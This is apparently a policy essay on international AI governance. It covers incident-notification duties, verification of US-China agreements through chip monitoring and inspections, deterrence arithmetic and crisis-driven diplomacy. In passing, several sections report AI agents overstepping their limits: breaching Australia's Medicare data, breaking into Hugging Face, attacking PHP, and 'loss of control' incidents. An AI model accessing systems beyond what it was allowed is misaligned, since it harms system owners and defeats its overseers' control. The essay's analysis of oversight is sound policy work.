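### What a duty to notify would need

Auditors will miss some breaches, so the country affected needs to hear about them quickly. The Medicare case gives a good idea of what a rule would have to include.

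It would first have to define which incidents count. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" but defines the term only for AI systems, not for models, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. The definition also depends on harm, such as a death or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. An agent that reads some health statistics has probably not caused harm of that kind, and a developer may not know what harm the agent has done until the owner of the accessed system investigates.

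A rule that covered every misbehaving agent would produce far too many reports. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says 80 incidents showed a loss of control. A better trigger for reporting would be unauthorised access to a computer system that belongs to someone other than the developer. It would cover the Medicare breach whether or not the data mattered, but exclude an agent that misbehaved only on its developer's machines.

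The deadline for reporting a breach should start when the developer has good reason to suspect one, because waiting for certainty invites delay. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on network security, operators of important services must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Developers could follow the same steps, though even 24 hours may be slow. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers now exploit a new vulnerability about 10 hours after someone detects it, down from about two and a half years. Since a reporting deadline doesn't cover the time before discovery, the law would also need to require developers to log what their agents do and review the logs.

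Each country would have to name an office that can receive a report at any hour. The report should go to the country whose organisation runs the system, even if the server is in another country. Bills in Congress would not create this arrangement. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, as De Mooy describes it, the Commerce Department would inform congressional leaders and committees. The channel that the United States and China are discussing would connect only those two governments.

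Australia can impose a duty on OpenAI because OpenAI wants Australian customers. Barbados has much less leverage. Small countries would be better protected if the state where a developer is based required it to notify any country whose systems its models had broken into.

The notice would also have to stay confidential for a while, because it could describe a flaw that the owner hasn't fixed or reveal how capable an unreleased model is. The recipient could share the details only with people who need them for repairs, and publish a summary once the flaw is fixed. Developers may also stay silent because they fear fines, so Australia plans to give those who report on time some protection from penalties. That protection should cover the incident they report, but not a months-long failure to supervise their agents.

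National secrecy could still delay warnings to other countries. Executive Order 14409 calls for nondisclosure rules on the models that developers share with the government, and outsiders can't tell whether the framework also limits what developers may tell foreign governments. An international agreement should make clear that a state can't use such rules to delay a warning.

States accepted a duty like this after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. By September, states had adopted a convention that requires a country where a nuclear accident happens to tell any other country it may affect what happened, when and where. Reporting accidents that involve nuclear weapons is voluntary. An AI agreement with the same exception would still have required someone to tell Australia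 about an agent that was collecting health statistics.

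## Whether rival states can agree on rules and check them

David Sacks, the White House adviser who defended the June order, thinks an AI agreement with China would be foolish because nobody could check it. In September he contrasted AI with the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union and told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

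Rival states can reach an agreement even if they distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles despite deep distrust, partly because each could count the other's launchers from satellites. The more a state could gain by cheating on an AI agreement, the better the checks would have to be.

### When cheating pays

Call the gain from cheating G, the loss if the other side catches the cheat L, and the chance of being caught p. On average, cheating costs a state p × L, so it has no reason to cheat as long as

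p × L ≥ G

The loss has to include everything that follows from being caught, such as penalties, any gains the cheat has to give back, and the harm done when the other side stops complying too.

Suppose a state would gain 5 units by secretly training a forbidden model and lose 20 if caught. Deterring it requires at least a 25% chance of detection (5 ÷ 20). If the gain doubles to 10, the required chance rises to 50%. If the gain exceeds 20, even certain detection would not deter it.

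Belief in a decisive lead therefore makes agreement difficult. A government that expects the first country with a much stronger system to stay ahead for good will put a very high value on G. It may also put a low value on L, because a country that has won has little to fear from its rivals' penalties. If the gain doubles to 10 and the loss halves to 10, the other side would have to catch every violation. According to the Associated Press, Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". The case for national control also rests on the value of a lead, though a lead of a few months is worth much less than a permanent one.

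Better verification raises p. If one inspection has a 10% chance of finding a hidden training run, three independent inspections have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³), which is enough when the gain is 5. When the gain is 10, it takes seven inspections to pass 50%.

In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt that side could accept, rather than a calculation. Inspections also gave the visitors a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

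The condition also assumes that the other side detects cheating in time. If inspectors discover a forbidden model a year after its developer finished it, the cheating state may already have most of the benefit.

### What inspectors could check

Most proposals start with computing power, because the chips take up space and use electricity. Both the rescinded American rule on model weights and China's draft export controls set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but runs at 40% of that speed in practice, would need about 69 million hours to reach that threshold. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 such chips, which would draw around 30 megawatts, roughly what 25,000 American homes use. A government would find it hard to hide a site that size from satellites, though it could disguise the site's purpose or spread the work over smaller sites.

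*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains how an agreement could build on this. The parties would set the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, then decide which types of chip to track. The paper covers specialised AI chips but leaves open whether someone could break the rules with large numbers of ordinary graphics cards. It assesses only technical feasibility, not whether governments would accept the checks.

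*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates several checks by how well established and how intrusive they are:

| Check | What it involves | How established | How intrusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Visiting a data centre and looking at which chips are there | Established | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Inspecting the data centre by camera | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, but only during setup |
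| Location by signal delay | Timing a chip's replies to trusted computers nearby | New | Not invasive |
| Audit of cloud companies | Checking how much computing power each customer gets | New | Relatively invasive |

Signal delay can be used to check a chip's location because no signal travels faster than light. In an optical cable, light covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a trusted computer in Frankfurt within five thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of Frankfurt. A smuggler with the chip in Shanghai could delay its answer but could not make it arrive early enough to pass. The check depends on each chip having a secret identity that nobody can copy to another machine.

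A chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's models. Inspectors would therefore have to tell training from ordinary use. Data-centre operators could hand over their logs, or the chips could produce cryptographic proof of the work they had done without revealing the developer's methods. Such proof would be much less intrusive, but it would require hardware that is ready and that both sides trust.

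A state could also keep a secret cluster of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that such a state would probably still want to use its monitored chips, because it might develop a forbidden method in secret and then need a large declared data centre for the final training run. Inspectors might catch it there by reviewing large runs for new methods and the training data for forbidden improvements. This is probably the most intrusive check, because a training method is among a developer's most valuable secrets. The review would not catch a state that had enough hidden chips for the final run.

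In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones, for perhaps ten years. One of the researchers, Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the new chips would restrict certain operations that are needed to train a model but not to run one. Inspectors could then focus on a few chip factories instead of every training run. However, the data centres that trained today's models would still have their old chips, and somebody would have to count or retire those.

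Some safety rules, such as a requirement to test models in a sealed environment, have little to do with computing power, so checking them means auditing the developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty requiring audits of any model above a computing threshold and of its developer's information security and management. National AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The auditors would learn how strong the unreleased model was and how well the company guarded it, which is what a foreign intelligence service would most like to know. They would also need better methods, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims.

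### What nuclear and chemical inspections suggest

States already let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material against each country's declared stock and uses seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to notice within a month if that much unused plutonium goes missing.

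Nuclear inspection works best at sites the inspectors know about. After the Gulf War in 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. In response, states agreed in 1997 on stronger powers for inspectors, including visits to more places and the right to take environmental samples. A hidden cluster of AI chips would pose a similar problem, but it would leave no radioactive traces.

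Chemical factories are a closer match for AI, because a plant that makes pesticides may be able to make ingredients for a nerve agent. Since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have visited commercial plants as well as military sites. To protect trade secrets, the host can cover equipment or switch off computers unrelated to the inspection. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member is publicly known to have done so. The power may still deter cheating, or its lack of use may only show that governments are reluctant to accuse each other.

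Declared chemical weapons are easier to check than hidden ones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, used sarin in 2017, according to the OPCW's own investigators.

Software makes these problems worse because weights are easy to copy and better training methods can reduce the computation a given model needs, whereas plutonium will be as hard to produce next year as it is now. If the computation needed fell by two thirds a year, a training run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,200 in two years. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold and looking for smaller sites.

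War on the Rocks adds that solving one problem can make another worse. Inspectors could use AI to find violations in a data centre's records, but the same analysis would reveal more of the host's secrets. The host might then insist on sharing less, and opponents of the agreement could point to the gaps and demand more checks.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, from Oxford, finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They did restrict chemical weapons, but most armies could do without them. A limit on frontier AI would therefore be new, unless the great powers come to see the technology as too dangerous to be useful.

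Aviation offers another way to penalise countries that break the rules. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that AI resembles flying more than nuclear weapons, because people already use AI every day and the rules have to let it develop. In 2021 the United States decided that Mexico's aviation regulator fell short of international standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to American cities until 2023. Governments could similarly refuse AI products from a country that didn't enforce common rules. That would raise L for a company with customers abroad, but it wouldn't affect a secret model that an army built for its own use.

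### Martin and Kelly on mutual restraint

In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their claim is much more hopeful than Sacks's. Whether it is right depends on what each government expects to get from racing ahead alone.

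A simple game with made-up numbers shows the difference. Each state can restrain its developers or race, and the numbers are what one state gets:

| What this state does | The other restrains | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It restrains its developers | 10 | 0 |
| It races, and a lead is decisive | 15 | 4 |
| It races, and the danger outweighs the lead | 8 | 4 |

If a lead is decisive, a state does better by racing, whatever the other state does. Cheating on an agreement then gains it 5, as in the earlier example, so the agreement needs both inspections and a serious penalty. If racing alone is dangerous enough to be worth only 8, a state prefers restraint as long as the other state also holds back.

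Even then, a state would be making a mistake if it restrained its own developers while the other raced. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if a state is at least two-thirds sure that the other will do the same, and verification could give it that confidence. So Martin and Kelly's claim is plausible for governments that take the danger seriously, but those governments still need a way to check on each other.

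*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit. Its proposed limits apply to the process of making a model. They are easier to audit than limits on abilities because an auditor can check whether a developer completed a required test without first predicting what the model will be able to do.

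Several weak checks can also add up to a fairly strong one. Suppose company reports have a 30% chance of exposing a violation, an independent audit has a 40% chance, and chip monitoring has a 20% chance. If the checks are independent, a violation escapes all of them about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8), so the chance of catching it is about 66%. That would satisfy the condition even with a gain of 10 and a loss of 20. The real figure would probably be lower, because a government that hides a project will try to hide it from every check.

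An audit can catch a developer that does less than the rules require on a known model. Audits can't be relied on to expose a secret state project, because the auditors would work for the government that was breaking the agreement. Each side would also want a say in who audits the other's developers. Beijing is unlikely to rely on evaluators chosen by OpenAI, and Washington is even less likely to rely on those chosen by the Chinese government.

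### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far chosen steps that are much easier than limiting development. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

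The White House called the talks the U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular talks followed. Yet the September exchange was described as the first AI dialogue between the two governments, according to Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026).

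The announcement left out most of what the channel would need to work. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no start date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about the threshold for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the breach of Australia's Medicare data would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic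 rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, so that officials have the information to share.

An incident channel easily meets the cheating condition. A government that stays silent about an accident avoids some embarrassment and keeps a few technical details to itself. If that is worth 1 unit, and being caught would mean a loss of 20, a 5% chance of detection is enough. The chance is probably higher, because the country harmed by the accident may notice it. Silence is also dangerous because that country might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. For reasons like these, The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* treats incident management as the most feasible form of cooperation.

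Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he said the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The official Chinese summary also promised greater cooperation on AI (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

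The leaders therefore discussed AI before the end of November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or the opening of the incident channel. The promised exchange took place if a conversation between the two presidents counts as one.

Neither country can check the promise about military decisions. An outsider who sees a missile strike can't tell whether an officer approved it or only watched a screen. The agreement might still hold, because most commanders want to control their own weapons and may see little to gain by breaking it. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, with no means of checking it.

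Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips and on renting them remotely. Washington may have good reasons, but a penalty deters cheating only if a state can avoid it by complying. If China expects stricter chip controls whatever it does, threatening them adds nothing to L. The threat is even weaker if China no longer wants the chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, because they are building their own supply.

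Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an opinion article in Chinese state media, objects that the language of arms control could disguise one-sided limits and lock the existing technology gap into international rules. The complaint is self-interested but reasonable, because a country that is behind gains little from a limit that stops it from catching up. The article supports cooperation on incident reporting and on tests for agents that exceed their permissions, where Chinese commentators and Bessent want much the same thing.

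### Calls to pace the frontier

People who work on frontier models have asked for more than an incident channel. "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement on automated AI research, now has nearly 1,400 signatories from leading companies, according to Regroup Playbook. They want international tools for controlling the pace, and those tools would have to include ways to verify restraint.

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, without waiting for other companies. Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

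Evaluators inside a company could later help check an international agreement, since they would know which models the company was training and whether it followed its own rules. Accepting them is a much smaller burden than slowing down, which probably explains why Anthropic was willing to do it alone. Slowing down together is much harder. Amodei and Altman asked for international cooperation at the United Nations later that month, but Trump rejected the idea in his own speech. Sacks had already said that China had refused to slow down. Each government can therefore cite the other's refusal as a reason not to act.

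In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They worry that governments would regulate badly or let a few companies capture the rules. If pacing becomes necessary, they would first define when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing models. They want the United States to prepare now, including by speeding up development of verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties".

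They also recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. A larger lead would give China more reason to accept limits on both countries. But it could also persuade American leaders that they were about to win and so had more to lose by agreeing. According to War on the Rocks, two rivals are most likely to accept monitoring when neither can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

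For that reason, War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would warn each other about large training runs instead of stopping them. Each would declare any run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. A state that broke this rule would gain only some secrecy, so weaker checks might be enough. The warnings could still make both sides safer, because governments that know what their rivals are building have less reason to panic.

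### Whether it takes a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) suggested that rapid progress towards global rules "may only become politically feasible in the event of a crisis". The think tank argues that only a crisis would make the consequences of doing nothing too great to ignore.

The Cold War gives this some support. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in October 1962. By the following summer, they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed the partial ban on nuclear tests. The Chernobyl accident led to a convention on notification within five months. But states negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 ban on biological weapons and the first limits on long-range missiles without a comparable emergency first. Those agreements took years, which is consistent with Chatham House's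 claim about rapid progress, but they show that slower progress is possible without a disaster.

The events of 2026 are a closer test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and about ten weeks later Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. Alarm about runaway agents probably helped, though other business between the two countries had also brought the leaders together. Governments still did not agree to limit development after the attacks on PHP in October. Supporters of the crisis theory may be right that none of these events was bad enough, but the theory is hard to disprove if they can say that about every crisis that changes little.

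Elections may create another opening. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash, and says four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Trump can still veto a bill, and even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Congress also can't negotiate with China on the president's behalf, so the election is more likely to produce domestic rules than a treaty.

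A crisis could also make agreement harder. If a power grid failed and American officials blamed a Chinese model, the public might demand retaliation before anyone knew the cause. An accident that clearly came from a country's own laboratory would be more likely to persuade its government that racing is dangerous.

Even a crisis that convinced both governments to accept limits would not give them the means to check each other. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because the superpowers, though frightened enough to sign a treaty, still disagreed about inspections. States did not adopt a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force. Governments can develop checks for AI before they agree on any limits. *Near-Term Verification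 Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests starting with the enforcement of export controls, where the United States already wants to know whether its chips are where the buyers say they are.
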